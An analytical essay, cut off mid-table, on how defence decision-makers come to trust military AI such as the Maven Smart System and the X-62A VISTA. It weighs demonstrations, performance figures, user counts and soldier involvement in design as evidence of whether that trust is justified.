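# Trust of Defence Decision-Makers in Military AI and What Would Justify It

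## What trust in military AI means and who has to give it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intelligence, plan operations, propose targets and, in some weapons, select and attack them. Most people who depend on this software did not build it and cannot inspect it, and its workings are often too complex for anyone to follow. Trust in military AI is their willingness to depend on such a system because they expect it to perform as needed, when its failure would cause harm. Engineers, ethicists and defence analysts study what produces this trust and whether it depends much on how well the systems work.

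A commander in a headquarters might see a building on a screen, with its coordinates and a recommendation to strike, which software has assembled from drone video, intercepted calls and older intelligence files. The commander has a few minutes to approve the strike, reject it or ask for more information. Marijan (2025), in *Trust by Design?*, cites press reports that some operators of Israeli targeting software in Gaza spent only about 20 seconds on each target, and in many cases checked only that the person was a man. Israel has not disclosed its procedures, so it is unclear how typical that was.

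A commander who approves a system's output is relying on it, whether or not they trust it. They may doubt the software and approve anyway, because there is no time to check or because superiors expect it. Devitt (2018) gives an everyday example of reliance without trust, in which people hand personal data to services that they do not trust and that do not deserve trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that supplies much of the field's vocabulary, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, with workload and self-confidence among the factors that affect whether one leads to the other. It points out that operators who trust a machine and intend to use it sometimes lack the time to engage it. A log of approvals is therefore poor evidence that commanders trust their software. Nor does a survey in which officers profess trust reliably show what they would do with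 only two minutes to decide.

### Why more trust is not always better

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches the automation's capabilities, so calibrated trust rises and falls with how well the system performs the task at hand. Overtrust exceeds those capabilities and leads people to misuse the system, while distrust falls short of them and leads people to neglect a useful one. Their examples are civilian. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills distrusted automatic controllers and rejected them, though the controllers could have helped.

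For the commander with the recommended target, the possibilities look like this:

| | System is trustworthy for this task | System is not trustworthy for this task |
|---|---|---|
| **Commander trusts it** | A sound recommendation leads to action in time | Overtrust: the commander strikes the wrong building |
| **Commander does not trust it** | Distrust: the commander throws away a sound recommendation and falls back on something slower or worse | The commander rejects a bad recommendation, and the loss is the money and time that went into the system |

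A good demonstration, a polished interface or an order from above can make commanders trust a system (moving them from the bottom row to the top) without making the system any better (moving it from the right-hand column to the left). Raising trust therefore helps if the system is good and does harm if it is bad, so anyone trying to raise trust needs to know which kind of system they have. Lee and See's first piece of advice to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." The two bad cells correspond to habits that psychologists call automation bias (following wrong advice) and algorithm aversion (rejecting right advice).

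The table simplifies the problem, because trustworthiness comes in degrees and the same product can be more trustworthy for one task than another. Lee and See have two further terms for this. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A commander who is about equally sure of a system that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function, and to conditions at a particular moment. The same software might be good at finding vehicles in clear daylight video and bad at detecting that a building has changed hands since someone last updated the file. A commander who trusts the system as a whole would then trust it too much on the second task, and a decision could easily depend on that task.

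Calibration also leaves out the reasons for trust. A commander who trusts a good system because a friend in another unit liked it has the right level of trust only by luck, and will have no way of noticing if the next software update makes the system worse. Trust is warranted when good evidence about the system in its intended use supports it. Military documents often call this "justified confidence". Marijan's term "assured reliance", which means reliance backed by clear claims, evidence and accountable people, is nearly equivalent. These terms are used loosely in the literature. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, objects to experts who conflate trust with justified confidence, but defines trust as the decision to use a technology on the perception that it will reliably perform as expected, and lists "calibrated trust" among other names for this idea. Calibrated trust in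 Lee and See's sense is a different idea, because the perception in Lushenko's definition can be mistaken.

### Who trusts whom

In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, Balis and O'Neill (2022) start from the premise that military decision-making with AI needs trust at every level, from operators and commanders to political leaders and the public. But these groups are not all trusting the same thing.

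The operator trusts an output, for example that a shape is a missile launcher or that a radio signal belongs to a particular unit. This trust is the easiest to correct because the operator can often check the raw video.

The commander trusts a system over many outputs, and also trusts the people who operate it. Lee and See call this trust in the operators "meta trust", meaning confidence that other people's trust in the automation is appropriate. If an analyst has already approved a recommended target, the commander is relying on the analyst to have doubted the software when doubt was warranted. When Lee and See wrote, they knew of no research on how trust develops in groups that share responsibility for automation.

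A political leader usually sees neither the output nor the system. A minister who authorises a class of uses relies on a department's assurance that someone has tested the software, trained the operators and would report a failure. This is trust in an institution, and it is reasonable. Lee and See note that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the role. But such trust depends on someone lower down having checked the system. If the analyst assumes that the testers checked, the commander assumes that the analyst did, and the minister takes the commander's calm as evidence, then all three are relying on a test report that none of them has examined.

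The public and other states are outside this chain. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) adds allies, who need confidence in each other's developments. Balis and O'Neill see a practical difficulty there, since most large Western operations involve coalitions whose partners may disagree about which uses of AI are acceptable.

Balis and O'Neill also divide trust by its object, into five "trust points":

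- the purpose for which a force uses AI (deployment trust)
- the data that goes in
- the process that turns data into results
- the output
- the surrounding organisation, including headquarters structure and command arrangements

The paper describes these five points as multiplicative, so zero trust in any one makes the whole zero. This is a sensible warning, because a commander who believes that the enemy has planted false data should not care how good the algorithm is. But it is of little use as a formula, because the five points have no scale. It also concerns how much people trust, not whether they should, so a force could score well on all five and still be in the top right cell of the table. The paper builds on an earlier report by QinetiQ, a defence technology company, and is mainly about getting AI adopted well, though it also warns against over-trust, particularly "trust and forget"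 habits.

Balis and O'Neill's most useful observation may be that trust in a system can come from trust in the people behind it. In 2022, users had high confidence in the British decision-support systems they looked at, partly because the algorithms were simple and partly because the few users had either helped to develop them or knew the people who had. A retired French colonel gave them a parallel that didn't involve AI. When the French army brought in machines to pack parachutes, the parachute regiments lost confidence. The army restored it by making the machine's supervisor jump with a machine-packed parachute chosen at random. Balis and O'Neill expect this sort of trust to weaken as systems spread to people who have never met a developer.

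### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the "loop"

The commander's software is a decision-support system, which gathers and analyses data and offers information or recommendations to a person who decides. An autonomous weapon can identify, select and engage targets without a human operator intervening. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that "military AI" is too broad a label for useful debate, because a criticism of one kind of system often does not apply to another. For example, a critic might object to an autonomous weapon because no person chose the target, but to a decision-support system because a tired person approved whatever came up on the screen.

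The largest documented example of decision support is the American Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It combines data streams and intelligence from many sources for commanders and speeds up finding and choosing targets. According to the Pentagon's AI chief, in Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that a five-year contract was meant to extend access to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations. By September 2026 Maven had over 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January, before the war with Iran, according to a senior Pentagon official cited in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. In October the Marine Corps opened it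 to all its commands, according to Terrill (2026), *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. These figures measure access and use, so they bear on reliance but do not show whether the trust is calibrated. They do show that most users can no longer rely on borrowed trust of the parachute kind, since very few of 100,000 people can know a developer. Britain and NATO had begun trials of AI in command by 2022, but Balis and O'Neill describe those as limited in scale and scope.

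Three phrases describe how much control a person has over a system. With a human "in the loop", people develop the options, choose one and carry it out, or at least the system does nothing until a person acts. With a human "on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can step in. Many missile defences work this way because an incoming missile leaves too little time for a human in the loop. With a human "off" or "out of" the loop, the system acts without human intervention, as some cyber defences do.

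Writers use these phrases inconsistently. Lushenko uses "on the loop" for people who supervise an algorithm's recommendations. That would put the commander on the loop, even though nothing happens until the commander approves. In a 2012 report quoted by Balis and O'Neill, the Pentagon's Defense Science Board argued that no system is fully autonomous, because humans supervise every system to some degree.

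A larger problem is that phrases such as "in the loop" specify who may intervene but not whether that person is in a position to judge. Balis and O'Neill doubt that a human decision to kill involves much more human agency than a machine's if algorithms have mined, sifted and interpreted all the data behind it. They call the line between supporting decisions and making them a "reassuring illusion". That is too strong as a general claim, because a commander with ten minutes, the raw video and real freedom to refuse is making a decision. The same commander with only 20 seconds and a summary would mostly be confirming one, yet would still be "in the loop". British policy asks for "meaningful human control, exercised through context-appropriate human involvement", which at least addresses the right issue, but Lushenko notes that it is unclear how anyone should measure it.

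### Whether a machine can be trusted at all

Some writers think "trust" is the wrong word. Trust between people includes a belief about the other person's goodwill, which is why breaking it counts as betrayal. Software has no goodwill, so on this view a commander can rely on targeting software but can trust only the people who built, tested and supplied it. Balis and O'Neill report this objection but keep the word in a narrower sense, to mean positive expectations about performance with no assumption about motive. Lee and See concede that automation has no intentions of its own, but add that it embodies those of its designers.

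Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that there are two kinds of trust. One requires only a judgement that something is predictable or reliable, and can apply to any artefact. The other rests on understanding someone's values, beliefs and dispositions. In the slides for a talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they call these "thin" and "thick" trust. Soldiers need only thin trust in a rifle or a truck, but they need thick trust in each other because battle produces situations that training never covered, where it helps to know why a comrade acts as well as what that comrade has done before.

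An autonomous weapon adapts to new situations, so its record is a weaker guide than a truck's, and it has no human beliefs or desires for a soldier to understand. More autonomy therefore means less trust, at least in the near future. Roff and Danks also hold that current ways of buying weapons, training soldiers and deploying forces give soldiers no way to develop the deeper kind of trust. They suggest giving the weapon a specialist handler (as military animals have), training it together with its whole unit, and developing it in a way that makes its purpose clear to everyone.

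Much of this argument does not depend on machines having values. In an Increment interview, *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks put it more plainly, saying that people want explanation and transparency because they cannot tell what a system will do in a surprising situation unless they know what it prioritises. A commander can want to know that without believing that software has a character. The argument is about weapons, though. With decision support, a person stands between the output and the strike and can catch some of the surprises, if there is time and the output looks odd.

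The evidence people should ask for depends on what they mean by trust. If trusting a machine means only expecting it to perform, a good record is enough while conditions resemble those in which the machine earned it. In war they often will not, partly because the enemy works to change them. The commander then needs to know how the system reaches its results and where it stops working, or needs to avoid using it in the new conditions.

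Responsibility also depends on what trust means. "I trusted the system" sounds like a complaint about an unreliable colleague, and it invites people to blame the software. But Danks points out that in Western militaries, the person who deployed the weapon answers for its failure. Lawyers already tend to think in terms of human responsibility. McFarland observes in *Reconciling Trust and Control* that AI developers usually describe people's relationship with a system as one of trust, which accepts some uncertainty about what the system will do, while legal discussions focus on whether responsible people can reliably guide it. Even if a developer persuaded every officer to trust an unpredictable targeting system, that would not address the legal concern.

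## Demonstrations, performance figures and other ways developers seek confidence

Few commanders or ministers will study a test report, so developers and the officials who sponsor their systems seek confidence in other ways. They demonstrate a system, publish figures on its speed, quote satisfied commanders and report how many people use it. Some technology executives also now hold military posts. Any of these can make a leader more willing to depend on a system, but some are much better evidence than others of whether it works.

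### The Air Force Secretary's flight

On 2 May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the US Air Force, sat in the front cockpit of the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing AI, while software flew it against an F-16 with a human pilot. Copp (2024) reports in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* that the flight lasted about an hour, at more than 550 miles an hour, and that the aircraft came within 1,000 feet of each other. After the flight, Kendall said he had seen enough to trust the AI, which was still learning, to decide whether to launch weapons in war, though he added that there would always be human oversight.

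A safety pilot sat behind Kendall on his flight at Edwards Air Force Base. According to the base, the X-62A's safety pilots can disengage the AI independently, and they never had to during its first dogfights in 2023. Kendall's flight consisted of set "test points", each part of a dogfight. Hatch and Kozaitis, in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*, write that neither man touched the controls during the entire flight. Another official version by the same writers, *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*, says only that they did not touch them "throughout several test runs", which leaves open who was flying between runs.

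Kendall had good reason to conclude that the software could fly a real jet hard and close to another aircraft without alarming the safety pilot. Deciding whether to launch a weapon is a different task, because the AI would have to establish that the other aircraft was an enemy, perhaps while that enemy jammed its sensors, and judge whether the rules of engagement allowed a shot. At Edwards the adversary was a colleague playing a known role, and none of these accounts describes the AI making such judgements. In Lee and See's terms, Kendall's trust lacked specificity, because he extended it from the flying he had seen to weapons decisions he had not.

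The flight was also unlikely to change his mind. According to Copp, he went to Edwards partly to make a public statement of confidence, and the Air Force had already flown about two dozen similar flights. It probably would not have put its secretary on board if those had gone badly. One more uneventful hour added little to the evidence from those flights.

Kendall could presumably read those records, but the public could not. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that officials withheld the AI's win/loss ratio for "national security" reasons when they announced the 2023 dogfights. The programme manager at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, claimed much less than Kendall, telling reporters that the purpose was to show that AI could be tested safely in air combat (Defense One, 2024).

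The French army's parachute test was better designed than the Edwards flight, because chance decided which parachute the supervisor responsible for the packing would use. At Edwards the test team chose the flight, and Kendall hadn't written the software. The flight was still good publicity, and Lockheed Martin (2024), one of the companies involved, put out a press release the next day. European companies hold similar demonstrations. In June 2025 the Swedish aircraft maker Saab announced that AI from Helsing, a German defence company, had flown a Gripen E fighter in practice combat beyond visual range, with a pilot aboard.

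### Why seeing a system work is still evidence

Developers have a good case for demonstrations. The X-62A's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, told Copp that until you actually fly, "it's all guesswork". Flight exposes the software to real air and sensors, including conditions that a simulator's builders may not have thought to include. A single success can also refute the claim that something is impossible. Edwards notes that testers had historically prohibited machine learning in flight because of the risk, so even one safe dogfight was newsworthy.

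A claim of reliability needs many more trials. Two dozen flights under conditions chosen by a sceptical buyer, with every result recorded, would be strong evidence of the sort Kendall needed. The evidence would be weaker if the developers chose the conditions, even if everyone was honest, because they tend to test what they expect to work.

Setting the date of a demonstration in advance also helps, because outsiders can then see if it doesn't take place. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 set July as the deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the department missed this deadline and, by mid-August, had made no statement about the projects' status. The demonstrations were supposed to prove that the strategy had produced real capability. The department's silence doesn't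 prove that the strategy failed to do so, since the projects may simply be late. But the same strategy requires the department to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release, so a delay in demonstrating AI need not delay its use. In November, *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that early results in the US services had in some cases fallen short of the hype.

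### Twenty people against two thousand

The best-known efficiency figure for military AI comes from Scarlet Dragon, the exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped to develop Maven. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that the corps used roughly 20 people to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's "time-critical targeting cell", which had more than 2,000. The paper gives no source for this comparison and does not define performance.

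Official accounts from 2003 suggest that the larger number describes something much bigger than a targeting cell:

| Group | Staff | Who gives the number |
|---|---|---|
| Corps targeting cell using Maven, in exercises | about 20 | Probasco |
| 2003 targeting cell | more than 2,000 | Probasco |
| Whole 2003 air operations centre, on 21 March | 1,966 | U.S. Air Force |
| Time-sensitive targeting cell inside that centre | 25 | Orban |

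The count of 1,966 comes from the U.S. Air Force's *Operation IRAQI FREEDOM* (2003), a tally of the air war, and is probably the origin of the 2,000, though Probasco doesn't say so. The centre ran an air campaign of more than 41,000 sorties, including refuelling, transport and leaflet drops. Orban's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, an Air Force article from the time, describes the cell that pursued fleeting targets as a "25-person team". If this is the cell Probasco had in mind, the exercise needed about five fewer people.

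That would be unfair to Maven, because the 25 used intelligence that others had gathered and worked with other planners in the centre before any attack went ahead, and Maven speeds up some of that work. A fair comparison would count everyone whose work each cell relied on, in 2003 and in the exercise, but Probasco does not provide one. Joe O'Callaghan, the officer who led Maven's development at the corps, has since put the saving much lower. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet summarising a report in The Economist, he said that with Maven, a tenth as many staff could plan a campaign as large as the Iraq War. That is a long way from one-hundredth, but planning a war is a different task from running a targeting cell, so his figure doesn't settle the matter.

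It is also unclear whether "matched" refers to the number of targets, the time each one took or something else. Over 30 days in 2003, the coalition flew 156 missions against time-sensitive targets, such as enemy leaders, and 686 against other mobile or important ones. That is about 28 missions a day. The corps's exercises built up from simple simulations to live fire at practice targets, which are easier to process quickly than people hiding in a city.

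Probasco reports no error rate for the 20-person cell. Government Executive's *Air Force assesses impact of Iraq campaign* (2003) notes that the Air Force's report on that campaign did not assess the accuracy of any of the bombs. The first omission is a pity, because errors are easiest to measure in an exercise, where the organisers know what every target really is. They may well have measured them, since the programme hired a separate company, MORSE Corporation, to test the software continuously.

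Tech Brew reports that in US military testing, as of 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with about 84% for human analysts. People review Maven's labels, so Maven and its reviewers together should do better than 60%. But reviewing takes time, and Army leaders hope that units using Maven will make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people split those decisions equally, with one person on each, they would have 72 seconds per decision.

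Another figure from the same exercises is easier to interpret. In the first Scarlet Dragon, in 2020, it took 743 minutes to pass a target digitally to the missile unit that struck it. By 2024 it took less than one minute, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. This is good evidence that data now moves faster, which matters if the target is about to drive away, but not that the system has found the right target. The 2020 target was an inflatable tank in an open field, which in a war would be a decoy.

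Probasco's paper is mainly about how the Army and its contractors worked together, and the comparison with 2003 is background. The corps collaborated on the paper, sharing data and giving the researchers access to exercises. The bigger problem is that later accounts repeated the comparison without adding an error rate. Army Times made a stronger claim than Probasco's, reporting that 20 soldiers had managed the "same workload" as 2,000. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, quotes the comparison as the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity gains. It also states that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", because people can quickly check the AI's labels. A minister who read the claim in all three places would therefore have only one piece of evidence.

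### Praise from commanders

Commanders who have used a system in war know things that no exercise can teach, and they have little reason to praise a tool that endangers their own people. In May 2026 Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads US Air Force Special Operations Command, told senators about a tool that his staff had used since the first day of the war with Iran. Seck (2026) reports in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* that the tool converts top-secret intelligence about threats to a lower classification and delivers it to cockpits in two to three seconds, a task that would have taken people 20 to 30 minutes.

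Conley said that the command had data indicating that the tool had saved many aircraft. The speed is easy to verify, but the number of aircraft saved is harder to establish because some would have returned without the tool. A senator would also want to know how often the tool missed a threat or released a secret it should have withheld. The answers might be in the data, but Seck's report does not include it.

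Other testimonials contain even less evidence. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days and called the result "magic on the battlefield", according to Harper. That total would include any strikes on the wrong buildings, so it doesn't measure accuracy. Stanley is also responsible for the programme, and Pirate Wires reports that he presented Maven's story at Palantir's own conference. An official who has publicly championed a system would find it awkward to report later that it disappoints.

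Praise from the soldiers in Probasco's paper is more convincing because they showed that they would stop using the system if it got worse. One soldier initially dismissed the technology as not working. Operators came to accept it with experience, but they switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling.

### Counting users

Maven had grown to over 100,000 users by September 2026, and officials treat this growth as evidence of its quality. Harper reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said everybody wants Maven "once they see the power of it".

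It is hard to tell whom the Pentagon counts as a Maven user. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and Palantir claims that the total has doubled every six months for over two years. The Pentagon's figure of 50,000 for January 2026 fits that growth rate almost exactly. But in March Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a book about Maven, told Democracy Now! that Maven had "more than 25,000 accounts". Manson may have had an older figure, or the Pentagon may count people who see Maven's output but have no account. Someone who opened an account for a training course and never returned might also count the same as an analyst who uses Maven all day.

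Even a precise count of users would be weak evidence of Maven's quality unless they were free to stop using it. Maven has replaced older systems, so some users have nothing to go back to. In March the deputy defense secretary ordered the department to make it a permanent programme. Much of the growth in use also came after the war with Iran began, when headquarters needed whatever targeting software was available. A better measure would be how many people keep using Maven for a task when they have a workable alternative. NATO allies also use Maven, so European governments face the same question about its quality, with largely American evidence to go on.

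### Executives in uniform

In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir; Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta; Kevin Weil, chief product officer of OpenAI; and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer. The Army said they would serve part-time as senior advisers.

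Armed forces need people who understand software, and an insider can tell a general when a supplier is promising too much. But a uniform also encourages what Roff and Danks call thick trust, which rests on shared values. Officers may reasonably trust a colleague in this way. The risk is that they will also trust the colleague's products, though the colleague's oath does not make those more accurate. Sankar's company makes Maven, and an executive who is entirely loyal to the Army can still overestimate software that they helped to build.

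### Sellers who know more than buyers

A developer has seen its system fail in ways that a buyer has not. The buyer sees the runs that the developer or a sponsor chose to show, and should discount them for that reason. Discounting hurts honest developers too, because a good system and a bad one can look the same in an hour-long demonstration. A developer with a good system can set itself apart by doing something that would hurt a developer with a bad one, such as letting the buyer choose the test without notice or handing over a full log of failures.

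Working at a loss is a less reliable signal. Probasco found that some companies did this on Maven, and takes it as evidence that contractors don't care only about money. The employees' sense of mission may well be sincere, but a company hoping for a large contract can justify early losses whether or not its product works. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, according to CSIS.

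Buyers share the blame for uninformative demonstrations. Jason Brown, quoted by Probasco, complains of "innovation theater", in which military sponsors happily pay for demos but few plan what to measure or when to stop. Asking for better evidence takes skilled staff, and the Pentagon is short of them. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts in February 2026. In May the department raised the number of advanced AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, but Kane and Chaudhry write that it did not expand its evaluation capacity to match.

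Outsiders can do little to supply the missing evidence. According to Lawfare, Maven has been exempt from journalists' freedom-of-information requests for years. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor (2026) on Maven's performance in the war with Iran.

Once a system is in use, the armed forces can become better placed than the company to find out which recommendations were wrong, if someone goes back to check. This knowledge will help the next commander or minister only if the forces record the errors and pass them on.

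## Bringing commanders and soldiers into the design

Armed forces can find many of a system's faults before they use it in war by having its future users work with its developers. Soldiers explain a problem, the developers bring a prototype, and the soldiers try it on tasks close to their real work and report what went wrong. The developers then bring a new version. After a few rounds, the soldiers know some of what the system does badly and whether the developers fix the faults they report.

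Involvement in the design ought to be a better basis for trust than a demonstration, because the developer no longer chooses everything the user sees. It partly explains why the British users Balis and O'Neill studied in 2022 had such confidence in their software. But people also tend to like what they helped make, and an officer who takes over the post two years later has neither the experience nor the attachment.

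### How the 18th Airborne Corps helped to build Maven

The best-documented military case is the 18th Airborne Corps's work on Maven in the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Probasco's team watched operators and developers work together at an exercise in June 2023, and interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors between that month and February 2024.

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017, Google left it in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir became the main industry partner, according to CSIS. The Army's first point of contact for the project was a military intelligence brigade, not the artillery. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel in charge, wanted AI to connect intelligence more closely with operations, and found willing partners in the corps, which often deploys at short notice. Interviewees told Probasco's team that this shift towards operations caused friction with the intelligence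 community, which had other plans for the money. Choosing which users take part is therefore a design decision, and this version of Maven solves artillery officers' problems because they helped to shape it.

The corps worked in 90-day cycles, in which developers built or changed part of the system, tested it, put it into an exercise and used the soldiers' feedback to plan the next version. Military buyers often fix detailed requirements at the start, but Joe O'Callaghan, who led the work, set goals and could change direction as the team learned. General Erik Kurilla, who commanded the corps, judged progress more by how efficiently the corps could find and engage targets than by whether the software had reached planned milestones.

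Goals suit software because nobody can predict what soldiers will want after a month with a prototype. But with a fixed requirement, testers know what counts as failure. If a contract requires software to find nine out of ten tanks in rain and it finds seven, it has failed, however much the soldiers like it. A team aiming for more efficient targeting can make progress for years without deciding how many missed tanks would be too many.

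Probasco's team confirmed that at least 21 companies took part, and some interviewees put the number as high as 70. A contractor called ECS Federal added and dropped companies, partly based on soldiers' reports. The programme sometimes gave several companies the same task, and at various times it had two user interface designers and several suppliers of image-recognition algorithms. Comparing two algorithms on the same images lets soldiers see what one of them missed, instead of judging only whether a single algorithm seems good.

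Companies also sent engineers to work beside the soldiers in exercises and on deployments abroad. The engineers taught people to use the system and noted which features were useful and which were frustrating.

The clearest success came when soldiers noticed that an algorithm was doing worse because the weather had changed. It still worked, but they knew it could be better, and they helped the developers improve it across different conditions. Soldiers work in all weather, so they caught a problem that a test team working mostly on clear days would have missed. Probasco doesn't report how far accuracy fell or how much of it the developers recovered. The episode is therefore good evidence that soldiers can spot a decline, but not of how large the decline has to be before they do.

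Probasco gives much of the credit to leaders who were "trilingual", meaning they understood military operations, AI and government contracting. O'Callaghan was an experienced artilleryman who also knew how to work with the contracting rules, and Cukor had once overseen acquisition officers. Contracting knowledge matters because an officer without it could agree on an improvement with a developer and then wait a year for permission to pay for it, by which time the soldiers would have stopped reporting problems.

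All this comes from a study of what produced one success, so it doesn't show how often the same methods fail, or whether a corps that had simply bought the finished software would have trusted it less.

### From a basement to a buying office

Scarlet Dragon began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise at the corps's headquarters and now takes place three times a year, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Scarlet Dragon Links Military, Industry to Test Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*. At the December 2025 exercise, an imagery technician praised it for having no "defined timelines or deliverables". Anyone can propose an idea, and the corps will try it. This informality helps the corps hear from junior soldiers, but it would be unsuitable for a test.

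By 2024 the corps did have something closer to a test. In AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*, a report from a conference on military technology, Brigadier General John Cogbill, the deputy commander, said that the corps checked its algorithms every 90 days against a baseline from 2020 and that they improved every time. People stood over the analysts as they said whether something the software had labelled a tank was one. Repeating this measurement partly makes up for the lack of fixed requirements. As Cogbill described it, though, the check starts from what the software has detected, so it would catch a lorry labelled as a tank but miss a tank that had not been labelled, unless someone also counted the tanks. An analyst who sees the label first may also be more inclined to agree with it.

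Cogbill gave Maven a "C" and said that the corps would welcome anything that performed better. This is more reassuring than an "A" would have been, because the corps had done as much as any unit to shape Maven and its deputy commander was still willing to call it mediocre in public. Cogbill also said that the corps had closed its data warfare company, set up in 2022 to manage innovation projects, and that it had no money of its own to innovate.

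The Army has since given the work a permanent site. The Joint Innovation Outpost opened at the corps's base in January 2026, with its own acquisition staff and authority to make decisions worth up to $50 million, according to Breaking Defense's *With Joint Innovation Outpost, Army ‘operationalized an acquisition cell’* (2026). Rob Braun, the corps's chief technology officer, said each exercise lasted only three weeks, so work on long-term problems went "in fits and starts". He wants companies to work on set problems between exercises so the corps can learn earlier which systems work. Companies now apply with a nine-line form, which officials hope will replace proposals that can exceed 900 pages.

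The outpost shortens the path from a soldier's complaint to a purchase. But it also lets one office request, try and buy a product. If the product disappoints, the people best placed to say so are the ones who chose it. The outpost's director expects some products to skip Scarlet Dragon and go straight to a "quick buy and test", but it seems wrong to buy before testing.

*XVIII Corps' ODT modernize operational problem solving* (Lopez, 2026), published on the Army's website, describes a formal process through which soldiers can now submit problems. A team of soldiers from different ranks and specialties first works out whether software could solve the problem. It then interviews the people affected, holds workshops to map their daily frustrations, and tests a product several times before anyone depends on it. The team also tells soldiers early what it can't do, which should help keep their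 expectations realistic. The stated aims are to meet operational requirements and to satisfy users, but a product could satisfy users without meeting those requirements.

This sort of work can reveal problems that a demonstration would not. At a Scarlet Dragon exercise in spring 2026, the corps was looking at a dashboard that predicts what supplies units will need. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that supply data from the front can be 18 to 24 hours old, and inaccurate, by the time it reaches the corps. A commander with excellent software could therefore still be planning with fuel figures from the day before. The junior soldiers who file the reports know this best, and the corps is now examining whether they could send their reports directly to Maven from encrypted devices.

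By August 2026 the corps was also testing components separately before combining them. *XVIII Airborne Corps tests counter-UAS tech with industry partners* (Hocson, 2026) describes three days in which more than 50 companies met at the outpost to plan a defence against drones. Soldiers flew representative drones against individual sensors to see what each could detect, track and characterise, ahead of the September exercise. Testing sensors individually gives much better evidence than a soldier's general impression of a whole system, where one sensor's good performance can obscure another's faults. The Army's account does not include the results.

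### Developers, integrators and users

Much of O'Callaghan's job on Maven was explaining soldiers and programmers to each other. O'Callaghan did not write the code or spend the day labelling tanks. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) calls people in this role integrators. The paper is about AI that advises leaders on whether to go to war, but most of its points about integrators also apply to targeting software.

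Integrators translate between developers and users. Developers often know little about military law or how a headquarters works, so the integrator has to tell them what decision the system will support and what data will really be available. Users often have no technical training, so the integrator has to explain what the output means. If the screen shows "tank, 90%", the developer might mean only that the algorithm gave the label a score of 0.9, while the commander might think that nine out of ten such strikes would hit a tank. The integrator has to notice this misunderstanding. People usually blame the design or the user when integrators do this badly, and nobody notices the work when it is done well.

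Müller and colleagues give an example from American military planning software in 2003. The tool gave planners a rich and flexible way to describe what they wanted, but they kept asking for "one simple way to enter the statement". The request was reasonable, because a planner in a hurry who wants to write "seize the bridge" does not want a complicated form. But the software might also need the deadline, the unit, and whether the bridge must still carry tanks afterwards, and it has to assume whatever the planner leaves out. Simply granting the request would have made the tool more popular but might have made its plans worse. An integrator could keep the simple entry and have the software display its assumptions for the planner to correct.

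The user might be a general or a minister, while the integrator is a consultant on a short contract. Müller and colleagues warn that powerful users can override integrators' decisions or dismiss them, and that people who know this tend to keep quiet about problems. Ordinary ways of settling design disagreements, such as testing two versions on two large groups of users, do not work when there are only a handful of users and they leave office every few years. Integrators have some power because nobody can install the system without them, but the paper leaves open how they could or should use that power. Müller and colleagues recommend mandatory training, contracts and status that reflect the importance of the job, and structured discussions with users.

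At the 18th Airborne Corps, the integrator, O'Callaghan, benefited from being a colonel with a general's support. It would have been harder to report falling accuracy to a general who had already praised the system in Washington.

Müller and colleagues also list ten areas that integrators should attend to. They rate how well each group copes with its own version of each area, and the last column below lists the groups that received the lowest rating.

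| Area | What an integrator should ask | Who is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | Can I integrate this product responsibly, and should I? | Developers |
| Diversity and perspectives | Do my colleagues, superiors, suppliers and I understand the limits of our own thinking? | Developers |
| Handling data and development | Did the data come from authorised and ethical sources, and is it secure? | Users |
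| Data manipulation and output inference | Is the data good enough, and can users handle the output properly? | Users |
| Interpretation of the problem and its solution | What is the system optimising, and what will that do in real life? | Users |
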